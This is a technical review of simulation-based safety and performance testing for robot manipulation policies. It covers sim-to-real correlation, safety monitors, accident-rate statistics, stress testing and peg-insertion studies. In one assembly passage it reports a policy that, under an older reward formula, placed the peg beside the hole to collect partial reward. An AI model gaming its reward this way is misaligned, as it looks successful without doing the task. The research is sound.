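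Hickok's simulator overestimated real performance, while X Square Robot's underestimated it on these tasks. Hickok's policies were trained in simulation and X Square Robot's policy on real data, which may partly explain the difference, since each was less prepared for the setting it hadn't been trained in. If so, the same simulator could overestimate one policy and underestimate another, which would make a comparison between the two unfair.

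A correlation between simulated and real performance on one setup may not hold on another. Earlier tests of SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for testing robot policies, showed that it could rank policies correctly. But Hickok cites a later study of five policies, with 1,115 real runs, in which SIMPLER's rankings correlated only weakly with those from the real robot. A factory that changes its robot, cameras or type of work therefore needs to compare simulated and real results again.

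### What a success test can leave out

A simulator can predict task success well but omit what engineers would need to measure safety. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) builds a twin of a workspace from a short video and compares policies' success in the twin and on the real robot. The twin's physics engine simulates only the robot, the objects it can move and a supporting surface. Everything else appears in the camera images but has no solid shape. This setup is sensible for testing whether a block will land in a bowl, but it cannot register a collision with a shelf beside the robot.

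A simulator can correctly predict which instruction makes a robot grip harder but get the amount of force wrong. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tacinf*, tested eight versions of a policy that uses touch sensors and found a correlation of 0.998 between simulated and real success. They also told four of the versions to grip either firmly or gently. On all three tasks, the average force was higher with the firm instruction, both in simulation and on the real robot, but the simulated and real forces differed in size. A developer could use this simulator to check that "gently" makes the robot grip less hard, but would need real measurements to check that the force stays below a limit in newtons.

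Simulated tests can also leave out the time a model takes to compute a robot's movements. X Square Robot used OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot directly. The model succeeded in 36% of runs in unfamiliar conditions, slightly more than the company's own best policy. But it took more than 30 seconds to compute each set of movements, while the simulator paused. In a real hall, someone walking at 1.2 m/s could cover 36 metres in 30 seconds. The company says these results do not describe real-time control.

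### Scoring safety separately

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tests that measure safety as well as success. The tests cover 200 household tasks for a robot arm, such as taking an object from a crowded table, putting something in a drawer, or closing a jar before lifting it. Each task has a written goal and a separate list of safety conditions. Each also has four altered versions, with a different object colour, wording, object position or background but the same safety conditions.

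They write the conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Two kinds of statement are enough for all their tasks:

G ¬toppled

¬lifted W closed

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the first line requires that no object ever topples. W is a weak form of "until". The second line forbids lifting the jar until it is closed, but a robot that never closes the jar still obeys the rule if it never lifts it.

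Before each run, software turns every condition into a monitor with a few states. The monitor for the condition that a jar must be closed before it is lifted starts in a waiting state. At each simulated step, the software uses the positions and contacts of the objects to work out whether the jar is closed and whether it is lifted. The monitor moves to a satisfied state if the jar is closed first, or permanently to a violated state if it is lifted first. The monitor never stops the robot, so a run can count as both a success and a violation. Because the rules are exact, replaying the run gives the same result, which might not be true if an AI model judged a video.

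Success alone was a poor guide to safety. Peng and colleagues further trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations of the tasks, yet 6% to 21% of successful runs, depending on the model, broke a safety condition. Two of the models, versions of Pi 0 and Pi 0.5, succeeded in 32.0% and 31.8% of runs, but Pi 0 broke a condition in 23.8% of all its runs and Pi 0.5 in 17.5%.

The range of 6% to 21% depends heavily on the crowded-table tasks, which produced most of the successes and in which no simulated run broke a condition. Outside those tasks, 20% of Pi 0.5's successes (12 of 59) and 52% of Pi 0's (30 of 58) were unsafe. For each of the other two policies, the share was above 75%, but of only 33 and 13 successes.

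A low violation rate can be just as misleading. Three VLAs that had received no training on these tasks broke no condition in 78% to 83% of runs, which looks fairly safe. But they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and in many runs the arm never touched any of the relevant objects. When it did touch one, it went on to break a condition in 30% to 54% of runs. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects:

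violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

For Pi 0 before the extra training, this gives 56.3% × 29.6% = 16.7%. After training, it gives 95.8% × 24.8% = 23.8%. The trained policy was less likely to cause a violation when it handled something, but it handled things so much more often that it caused more violations overall. Developers need the rate per run with contact to see whether their training helped, but people who work near the robot are exposed to the overall rate.

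### Simulated and real violation rates

Peng and colleagues then tested their three best policies, Pi 0.5, Pi 0 and GR00T N1.6, on a real arm. They used one crowded-table task and one drawer task, which they shortened so that the robot only had to open the drawer and keep its path clear. Each policy ran 30 times in the familiar version of each scene and 30 times in altered versions, half with a different-looking target and half with the objects moved. This gave twelve combinations of policy, task and scene version, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

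Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for the violation rate. The three policies ranked in the same order of safe success in simulation as in reality for both tasks, in both the familiar and the altered scenes.

Adding up the results for the three policies makes the difference clearer. Each row below, except the totals, covers 90 simulated and 90 real runs.

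| Task and scene | Successes in simulation | Real successes | Violations in simulation | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, familiar | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Crowded table, altered | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, familiar | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| Total of 360 runs | 131 | 134 | 46 | 123 |

The robot succeeded almost the same number of times in simulation and reality, but the real robot broke safety conditions nearly three times as often. In successful runs, it broke them in 32 of 134, compared with 4 of 131 in simulation.

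The altered crowded table is the most worrying case. Pi 0.5 succeeded in 18 of 30 simulated runs there, all of them safe. The real robot succeeded more often, in 27 of 30 runs, but it broke a safety condition in 17 of the 30, including 14 of the successful ones.

In the altered drawer scenes, the policies with fewer violations in simulation had more on the real robot. Pi 0.5 had 4 violations in simulation and 19 on the real robot, Pi 0 had 6 and 14, and GR00T had 9 and 4.

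These results have several possible explanations. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. The monitoring software needs exact positions, which are not available for real objects, so an operator judged the real runs and may have counted small knocks that the software ignored. The simulated objects may also have been too stable. Across all the tests, seven policies completed nearly 5,800 simulated runs at crowded tables without a violation, which seems implausible given what happened at the real table. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by filming the real runs, tracking the objects in the video and applying the software's rules to the measured positions.

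Twelve points are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.09 would be compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6, and they are not fully independent because the same three policies appear in each scene. The experiment therefore does not prove that simulated and real violation rates are unrelated, but chance cannot explain a difference as large as 0 versus 53 violations in 90 runs. The tests involved household objects and no people, so the violations were events such as knocking over a bowl. Nobody knows whether rates of contact with workers would transfer better or worse.

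Simulation reproduced some *kinds* of unsafe behaviour. GR00T sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it, both in simulation and on the real arm. Engineers who see this in simulation can clear the space in front of the drawer or retrain the policy, but they should not use the simulated frequency to decide that the problem is too rare to fix.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

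Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real runs are expensive but have no simulation error. Engineers can combine them in a way that corrects the bias. They run the policy in simulation N times, then choose n starting situations at random from the same range and run the policy once in simulation and once in reality from each. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

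The simulated average may be wrong, but the pairs show how far it is wrong on average. The variance of the estimate is

Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − simulated) / n

and its square root is the standard error. With thousands of simulated runs, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how consistently the simulated and real results agree for the same start.

Suppose the container arm succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. The engineers then run 50 pairs. In 6 of them the arm succeeds in simulation and fails in reality, and in the other 44 the two results agree. The average difference is −6/50, or −12 points, so the estimated real success rate is 78%. The standard error is

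√( 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50 ) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 points. If the engineers used only the 50 real runs and found the same 78%, the standard error would be about 5.9 points. They would need about 80 real runs to reach 4.6, so the simulator has saved them about 30.

The gain disappears if the simulated arm has roughly the right overall success rate but fails from different starts than the real one. Suppose that in 9 pairs the arm fails only in reality and in 3 it fails only in simulation. The average difference is still −12 points and the estimate is still 78%, but the standard error rises to about 6.8 points, which is higher than with the real runs alone. Engineers can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight when they agree poorly with the real ones. The best weight here is about a fifth, which makes the estimate barely better than one from the real runs alone.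 The gain depends on whether a single policy succeeds and fails from the same starts in simulation and reality, so a high correlation between different policies' average scores does not guarantee it.

Simulation may not improve estimates of violation rates. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, every simulated run at the crowded table was free of violations. The simulated average would be zero and the correction would equal the real violation rate, so thousands more simulated runs would not make the estimate more precise.

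The method also depends on how engineers choose the pairs. If they leave out starts that look dangerous, as they understandably might with a real robot, the pairs measure the simulator's error only in safe situations. To avoid selection bias, they also need to run fresh pairs after choosing a policy. If all 50 pairs agree, the formula gives a standard error of almost zero, but 50 runs could easily miss a failure that happens once in a hundred, so very low accident rates need a different calculation.

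### Learned simulators as test beds

All the simulators above calculate motion from physical rules. A learned simulator, or world model, instead uses neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings of a two-armed robot handling mugs, ropes, boxes and piles of small objects. One network compresses each camera image into a set of numbers. Another uses the numbers for the last few images and the robot's actions to predict the numbers for the next image. A third turns the predicted numbers back into an image. To test a policy, the researchers show it this image, feed its next action into the prediction network, and repeat.

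This method avoids much of the work of building a twin, such as measuring friction or working out how a rope bends, because the network learns how things move from the recordings. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between how policies perform in the learned simulator and on the real robot, across several tasks and stages of training. Including early stages of training makes a high correlation easier to obtain, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

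The main technical difficulty is that errors build up, because the simulator predicts each image from its own earlier predictions. It runs for more than ten minutes at 15 images a second, which is over 9,000 images. Wang and colleagues added small errors to the earlier images during training so that the network would learn to tolerate them. In their comparison, other learned simulators gradually moved the robot to the wrong place or lost small details, which in a safety test could include a finger at the edge of the gripper.

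Larger video models may cover more situations. Wang and colleagues cite a system built on Google's Veo 2 video model that simulates both ordinary and unfamiliar scenes to assess policies' performance and safety. They point out that such systems are often closed, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

A learned simulator is also least trustworthy in unfamiliar scenes. Training rewards the network for predicting images close to the recorded ones, but doesn't enforce the laws of physics. If nearly every recording shows the gripper closing on a container and lifting it, the network may show a container rising even when the real one would slip, and the video can look convincing. Hickok cites research which found that published world models often predict success for runs that had failed in reality, which makes a policy look better than it is.

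Measuring harm is difficult even when the video is accurate. The images do not contain contact forces, so engineers cannot check a force limit directly. The monitors that Peng and colleagues use would also need software to estimate object positions from the images, and that software can make mistakes. Engineers could train several learned simulators and treat disagreement between them as a warning, much as SPiDR does with simulated variants, but this would not reveal an event missing from all their recordings.

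Before relying on a learned simulator, engineers can test it on recorded failures. They give it the first images and the robot's actions from real runs that ended in a drop or a collision, and count how often the predicted video ends the same way. These recordings must not come from the simulator's training data. A factory could collect enough recordings of dropped containers in a few days by deliberately using worn gripper pads, but it cannot deliberately cause collisions with people.

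## Estimating the rate of rare accidents

If the container arm injured someone once in every 10,000 deliveries, it would have a 99.5% chance of completing a 50-run test without injuring anyone. At one delivery a minute, day and night, it would injure someone about once a week. A few dozen runs are enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds nine times in ten, but far too few to estimate an injury rate this low.

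### What an accident-free record shows

Suppose accidents happen independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in n hours is

P(no accident) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

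By the rule of three, if a robot has no accident in n hours, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 3/n per hour. The rule also applies to runs, so 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 6% per run.

A demanding target might be one accident in a million hours. (Standards use a similar measure, dangerous failures per hour, for the reliability of safety functions.) Supporting that target figure takes 3 million accident-free hours, or about 342 years of continuous work by one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about four months. All the hours must come from the same policy in comparable workplaces, so retraining the policy restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier hours.

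A robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were exactly one accident per million hours, it would complete 3 million hours without an accident only 5% of the time. At one per ten million hours, it would do so 74% of the time. A single accident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the test then needs 4.7 million hours in total.

### Three million hours in a month

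Simulation can accumulate operating hours quickly. If 4,096 copies of the container hall run in parallel at real-time speed, they cover 3 million hours in about 30 days. In *Teaching Machines to Imagine* (2026), an interview published by the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, two NVIDIA engineers describe emerging platforms that run thousands of simulations at once for "safety validation" before deployment, but they give no accident rates.

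The simulated hours must use the finished policy. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which describes a fast way to train humanoids to copy recorded movements, warns that failures logged during training don't measure the finished policy's failure rate, because the policy is noisier during training and the conditions are randomised. The paper's failure counts come from a separate simulator that runs the policy as it would be deployed.

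Even then, the bound applies only to the simulated world. The real accident rate has two parts:

λ_real = λ_modelled + λ_unmodelled

Simulated hours provide evidence only about λ_modelled, and only if the simulator models those hazards accurately. Suppose a cleaning machine sometimes leaves a wet film on the floor, and once in 10,000 hours a worker slips on it and falls against the moving arm. This would happen about 300 times in 3 million real hours, but never in a simulation that leaves out the cleaning machine. The engineers would report a bound of one accident in a million hours when the real rate was at least 100 times higher. Running the simulations for a year would tighten the bound to about one in 12 million hours without making the hall any safer.

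Peng and colleagues recorded no violations in their simulated crowded-table tests. By the same rule, that result would put the violation rate below about 0.05%, but the rate in the real tests was 32%.

Only running robots in the real hall can reveal accidents caused by the wet floor. It would take 30,000 hours of operation there to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such accident. Ten robots running around the clock would reach that total in about four months.

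### Importance sampling

Plain simulation is also inefficient for measuring the hazards that engineers did include. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that if an accident has probability p per run, the relative standard error after m runs is about 1/√(mp). Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 accidents. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs.

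Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

1. Estimate p(x), the probability of each set of conditions x in the real workplace.
2. Choose another distribution, q(x), in which the dangerous conditions come up often.
3. Draw conditions from q, run the simulation n times, and record c = 1 for an accident and c = 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each result by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and take the average.

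The estimate is

P(accident) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(x_i) c(x_i)

For example, suppose a worker suddenly reaches towards the gripper in one of every 10,000 deliveries, and the arm fails to stop in time in 20% of those cases. The accident probability is 2 in 100,000 per delivery. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the worker reaches in about once, and there is probably no collision. With importance sampling, engineers can make the worker reach in during half of the runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 1,000 of the 10,000 runs end in a collision, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million runs to match that precision.

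The estimate is proportional to p. If workers actually reach in once in every 1,000 deliveries, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation runs will not reveal the error. Engineers have to use recordings from the hall to count how often people reach in.

The engineers can also choose q badly. Suppose workers stumble into the arm's path once in 50,000 deliveries, and the arm hits them half the time. The engineers concentrate on reaching, and their q produces a stumble only once in a million runs. In 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 runs, no stumble occurs, and the estimate omits a third of the real accidents. In the remaining test, one collision with a weight of 20 can raise the estimate to about 100 times its usual value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.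 If q never produces a stumble, the engineers won't see even an occasional odd result that could alert them to the problem.

He and colleagues use importance sampling to train robots. A neural network learns from earlier runs which conditions are likely to lead to failure, and the software then picks those conditions more often for training. In the walking task, it chooses among 10,000 patches of simulated terrain and keeps a small chance of choosing any of them. The finished system switches between the original policy and one trained on the risky cases. This reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tests. The network's risk score ranks conditions but does not estimate the probability of an accident. The method also cannot find failures on terrain outside the 10,000 patches.

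*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. These results come from numerical examples with a known mathematical description, which is not available for a hall full of people.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for something to go wrong. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending mid-air collisions. The policy or other system under test stays fixed, and a second program controls the disturbances around it, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. If x_t is the disturbance at step t, the search aims to

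maximise P(x_1) × P(x_2) × … × P(x_T), subject to the run ending in an accident

In the container hall, the program would choose what a simulated worker does at each step. It would get a higher reward for likely movements and a penalty if the run ended without an accident. The penalty is usually larger the further the arm stayed from the worker. Reinforcement learning or a tree search would then improve the program's choices over many runs. Suppose a worker can cause a collision by turning round, stepping back and reaching out, each with a probability of 10%. That sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, so the program would choose it over a stumble with a probability of one in a million.

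*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. But this bound applies to each sequence of events separately, so the total probability of an accident can be much higher. If 100,000 different sequences lead to an accident, each with a probability of one in a billion, the total probability is one in 10,000.

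Lee and colleagues also describe a version that searches for accidents that happen with one system but not another. Engineers could use it after retraining to find situations that the old policy handled safely and the new one does not.

In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) applied the tree search from this work to six simulated industrial robot cells. Colleagues who had not worked on the method built a safety flaw into each cell. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when somebody stood in front of the robot, but a person could walk round the mat and reach in from the side. In another, the speed limit kept collision forces within the permitted limits when the gripper was empty, but did not allow for the extra weight of a workpiece.

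In each run, the virtual worker chose one of six walking movements and one of six upper-body movements eight times, which allows about 2.8 trillion sequences. Each test had at most 320 runs. The tree search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 tests, and a random search missed it in 7. That difference could be luck, but the tree search also needed fewer runs on average in all six cells. In the cell with two robots guarded by separate laser scanners, the tree search averaged 69 runs and the random search averaged 174.

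Huck and colleagues rewarded danger without accounting for likelihood, so their search finds possible accidents rather than the most probable ones. Someone still has to judge whether a real worker might behave in the way that leads to each accident. The search failed once, when it converged on a collision below the force limit and did not go on to find a worse one. Huck and colleagues say the method cannot guarantee that a cell is safe and does not yet handle several hazards in one cell.

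### Generating scenarios

Engineers can also generate a large, varied set of situations and run as many of them as possible. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, did this for a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. One work cycle has six steps, and the worker has four possible actions at each, which gives 4,096 sequences. Most are impossible, because the worker can't put down a part before picking it up, so only 266 remained.

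The software simulated these sequences starting with those that had the fewest mistakes. For the riskiest ones, it then varied the worker's walking speed and where the part was put down, to see whether a collision could become more forceful. In 500 runs, this guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average and a random search found 26.7. In 300 runs, the guided search found 16.9 and the random search 17.2, so the guidance helped only with the larger number of runs. The simulated worker never strayed from the planned walking path, so the test could not find hazards that arise when people do.

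Other software varies physical conditions. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts with two robot arms in less than 14 hours on one graphics processor. Kim spread two thirds of the attempts evenly over ranges of conditions such as weight and, for one arm, friction. The rest focused on conditions in which that arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, to map more precisely where it starts to fail.

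The same arm with the same control program succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread attempts and 63.9% of the concentrated ones. Neither figure predicts its success rate in a factory, because Kim chose the conditions to cover a range, not to match how often each occurs at work. Turning such a map into a rate requires importance-sampling weights, which depend on measurements of how often real parts are heavy or slippery.

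### Finding failures and bounding their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. People often confuse these tasks and infer a low accident rate from a long search that found nothing, which is weak evidence because a search can miss whole groups of accidents. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), methods that search for failures tend to converge on a single kind.

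Simulation is well suited to finding failures because engineers can act on a single example without knowing how often it would happen. They can replay it, work out the cause, and check it on the real machine at low speed with a dummy in place of a person. If the simulator was wrong, they have lost only the time it took to check. A targeted search can also reveal faults that are hard to see in average results. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests robots whose tool must pivot about a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. Its search near the motors' limits revealed a known defect that had been obscured in the overall results of random testing.

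The best argument for estimating accident rates in simulation is that no other method can combine so many rare events before a robot is installed. Engineers can measure separately how often workers reach into the robot's workspace, how fast their hands move and how far the robot's arm travels while braking. They may never observe the worst values of all three together, but a simulator can combine them millions of times. The resulting estimate, such as "below one accident in a million hours", holds only if the measurements are right and the simulation omits nothing important. Such estimates are useful for comparing two layouts or scanner positions, because many of the simulator's errors affect both options similarly.

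Sampling can handle a detailed simulator, but it leaves cases untested, so it cannot prove that accidents are absent. Lee and colleagues explain that formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model by covering every possible case, but it struggles with large systems and often requires simplifications. Both methods can miss hazards that the model leaves out, such as a cleaning machine. The evidence therefore supports using simulation to find accidents much more than using it to certify that they are rare.

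### Checking simulated rates against near misses

Accidents are too rare to check a simulated accident rate directly, but engineers can compare near misses, which are more common. They might count one whenever the robot's arm moves faster than 250 mm/s within 0.3 metres of a person, using the same definition in the twin and on the factory floor. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) scores risk in more detail, using the robot's speed, its distance from parts of the person's body and the direction the person's head is turned. The researchers tried this score on recordings of an industrial worker with a robot.

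If the simulation predicts 2 near misses per 100 hours, the hall should have about 10 in 500 hours. If the cameras record 31, the simulated rate is too low by a factor of about 3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4. This check takes three weeks, and the recordings show what real workers do that the simulated workers did not. They can also reveal hazards that nobody modelled, such as a wet floor that causes an accident once in 10,000 hours but might make somebody slip near the arm every few hundred hours.

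Getting from near misses to accidents takes another step:

accident rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss becomes an accident

The hall had 31 near misses in 500 hours, or 0.062 per hour. To meet the target of one accident in a million hours, it could have at most one accident per 62,000 near misses. Observing that many near misses would take a million hours, so engineers would have to get the probability that a near miss becomes an accident from the simulator or assume it. If the simulated near-miss rate differs from the hall's, the simulation is wrong about something that matters, but it could still be wrong about how near misses lead to injuries even if the rates match.

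Published near-miss rates for robots trained in simulation are scarce. Truong and colleagues collected similar data when they counted the real Spot robot's close approaches, but these were to obstacles in a lobby, not people at work. Factories that start to collect near-miss data should use cameras separate from the robot's own, because a robot that fails to detect a person will also fail to log the near miss.

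## Manufacturing: assembly with tight fits and contact forces

Failed assemblies are much easier to count than accidents, because a robot can try to push a plug into a socket every minute and the result is clear within seconds. Insertion, or fitting one part into another, is also a demanding test of simulation because it depends on contact forces, which simulators often get wrong.

Two earlier projects established the approach. *IndustReal* (2023) transferred policies for several assembly tasks directly from simulation to a real arm, using cameras to locate the parts. *AutoMate* (2024) extended the training to 100 pairs of parts and produced a single policy that could assemble 20 of them. *Refinery* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with AutoMate's method as a baseline, and these succeeded in 76 of 100 real attempts.

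### From alignment to a seated part

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the peg is already in the gripper when a trial begins. An operator has guided the arm by hand to the finished position beforehand, so the software knows roughly where the hole is. The policy moves the peg over that point and turns it to match the hole's shape. If the estimated position is off by more than the clearance, the peg lands on the rim, and the policy has to search for the hole by pressing lightly and sliding the peg sideways until it drops in. It then pushes the peg to full depth while continuing to correct its position and angle.

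The last stage becomes less forgiving as the peg goes deeper. For small angles, the most that a peg can lean is about

θ = c / h

where c is the difference between the widths of the hole and the peg, and h is the depth reached. If c is 0.02 mm, a peg that is 1 mm deep can lean by about 1.1 degrees, but at 20 mm it can lean by only 0.06 degrees. A peg that entered slightly crooked can therefore bind halfway down. It then touches opposite sides of the hole, and pushing harder also increases the friction at both points, so extra force may not move it.

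The reward has to encourage these stages in the right order. Ma and colleagues compared two reward formulas. The older one uses the distance between points on the peg and their intended final positions. When a policy trained this way could not get the peg into the hole, it set the peg down beside the block containing the hole. This earned some of the reward because the peg was close to the right height.

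The new formula rewards sideways and angular alignment separately, and multiplies the reward for depth by

exp(−100 d)

where d is the sideways distance from the hole in metres. The depth reward is also zero unless the angle is within 1 degree of correct. A peg 20 mm to the side earns only 14% of the depth reward, whereas one that is 1 mm off earns 90%. In simulation, with a hexagonal peg and 0.1 mm of clearance, this change raised success from almost zero to 98.2%. The older formula reached 96.5% when the researchers first trained the policy on a shallower insertion.

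### What the policy senses

Ma and colleagues' policy receives 26 numbers and no camera images. The numbers describe the gripper's position and angle relative to the hole, its speed, the previous command, and the force on the fingertips in three directions. The force readings show which way the peg is catching, which the estimated hole position cannot.

At 0.02 mm of clearance, policies with force sensing succeeded in 75 of 80 real trials across four peg shapes, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without it. The difference was largest for L-shaped pegs, at 18 of 20 with force sensing and 6 of 20 without. In simulation, the policies with force sensing succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 20% to 29% for four conventional programs, including one that moves the peg outwards in a spiral until it reaches the hole. However, the conventional programs used the same settings at every clearance,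 and an engineer would normally tune them for each part.

A factory that monitors only the success rate might not notice a broken force sensor until it introduces a new part. In simulation, a policy trained on round holes succeeded in 97.1% of attempts on round holes, and in 95.8% when the force readings were set to zero. On L-shaped holes, which were not in its training, setting the readings to zero reduced success from 75.3% to 40.6%. The policy probably did so well on round holes without force readings because the readings were missing in about 30% of its training runs.

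Bronars and colleagues removed the force sensor as well as the camera. A force on the peg also acts on the arm's joints, so they move slightly differently than they would under the command alone. The policy learns to recognise contact from these differences, using the last 0.6 seconds of joint positions and speeds. In simulation, it slid the peg a median of 37 mm before seating it, compared with 95 mm for a spiral search. On a real arm, it succeeded in 173 of 237 trials (73%) across eight kinds of 3D-printed peg.

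This arm has fewer sensors that can fail, but it also provides less information about the part. The pegs slipped and turned in its fingers. In another set of real trials, the peg position calculated from the joints was off by a median of 6.6 mm at the end of successful insertions. A factory would need another way to confirm that each part was seated.

Cameras help a robot find the hole, but they can make its policy depend on the exact camera position. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested PACE, a system with two wrist cameras and a force sensor. With no training on the real robot, PACE succeeded in 112 of 120 real trials (93.3%) across four tasks, 2.7 percentage points below its success rate in simulation.

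PACE first trains a neural network to predict how the joints have moved from changes in the images and forces. Joint readings differ relatively little between simulation and reality, so the network learns to pick out the changes that correspond to real motion. It combines several successive readings using weights w that add up to zero. If a faulty sensor adds the same error b to every reading, its contribution is

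b × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = 0

so a constant error disappears from this part of the calculation.

The researchers then disturbed a gear-fitting task, running 20 trials for each disturbance. When they moved a camera 2 cm sideways, PACE still succeeded in 90% of trials. The success rate of a rival system that first calculates each part's position from camera images fell from 90% to 10%. Somebody cleaning or repairing the cell could easily knock a camera that far.

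The joint-prediction training mainly helped with transfer to the real arm. Without it, average success fell by less than 5 percentage points in simulation, but from 93.3% to 65.8% on the real arm.

### How the arm limits its force

Ma and colleagues limit force mainly through the controller that carries out the policy's commands. It makes the arm behave like a damped spring:

F = K e − D v

Here e is the distance from the gripper to its target, v is the gripper's velocity, K is the stiffness and D is the damping. In the main simulated training, K ranged from 100 to 300 newtons per metre, and each command could place the target at most 20 mm away in any one direction. When the peg was stuck, the spring could therefore push with at most 2 to 6 newtons in that direction, depending on K. On the real arm, the researchers halved the maximum distance to 10 mm.

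If the arm were stiff, with K at 100,000 newtons per metre, a target just 1 mm below the rim would make it press with 100 newtons. A policy that is gentle with one controller could therefore break a connector with another. Even a soft spring does not limit the brief impact when a moving arm first hits something, since that impact also depends on the arm's speed and mass.

Force sensing may reduce contact forces further. In the trials with hole positions wrong by up to 3 mm, Ma and colleagues' arm succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts with force sensing and 31 of 45 without it. The peak force averaged 2.65 newtons with force sensing and 3.08 newtons without it. The difference in successes is small enough that it could be due to chance. The averages also do not show the highest peaks, which are the ones that bend pins and crack housings.

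Bronars and colleagues instead discourage high forces during training. Once the policy has learned the task, they deduct reward whenever a joint's speed or commanded torque exceeds a sixth of the hardware limit. The penalty makes hard pushes less common but does not block them on the real arm.

### How insertions fail

The policies in *Refinery* sense only positions. Tang and colleagues found that in assemblies of several parts, the arm sometimes pushed hard enough to loosen or displace parts it had already fitted, because it had no force control. In other failures, the part slipped or rotated in the gripper.

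Dropped parts are a particular problem for robots with human-like hands. In *Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a five-fingered hand had to pick up a T-shaped peg from a table, turn it in its fingers and insert it. The policy was trained in simulation, first on moving simple blocks to random positions and angles, and then on insertion.

Its success on the real robot fell as the fit became tighter, from 10 of 10 trials when the hole was 10 mm wider than the peg to 9 of 10 at 2 mm and 6 of 10 at 0.5 mm. The average time for a successful trial rose from 6.8 to 11.1 seconds because the hand had to search longer. Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 83%.

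A policy trained only with blocks succeeded in 60%, 20% and 0% of trials at the same clearances. It tended to move straight towards the goal, whereas the fully trained policy searched around the hole and corrected its movements after contact.

Lum and colleagues also sorted the 18 failures in all 60 of their real trials, which included assembling a beam and screwing in a furniture leg:

| Cause | Failures |
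|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 6 |
| Dropped the part during insertion | 5 |
| Lost track of the part's position | 4 |
| Dropped the part while turning it | 3 |

Only five of the 18 failures came from the peg task, so the table does not show how tight insertions usually fail. The researchers could not tell whether small tracking errors had contributed to the other failures. On a factory floor, a robot that runs out of time may still be pressing on a jammed part, a dropped part can fall into the machinery, and a robot that has lost track of its part may move towards the wrong place.

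Some weak grips go unnoticed until something disturbs the robot. In an easier simulated version of the peg task, a policy trained without the block practice eventually learned to succeed almost every time, about as often as the policy trained with it. But it balanced the peg on the hand's thumb, and its success rate fell to about 20% under pushes of 10 newtons. The policy trained with blocks held the peg more firmly and still succeeded in over 75% of attempts under the strongest pushes.

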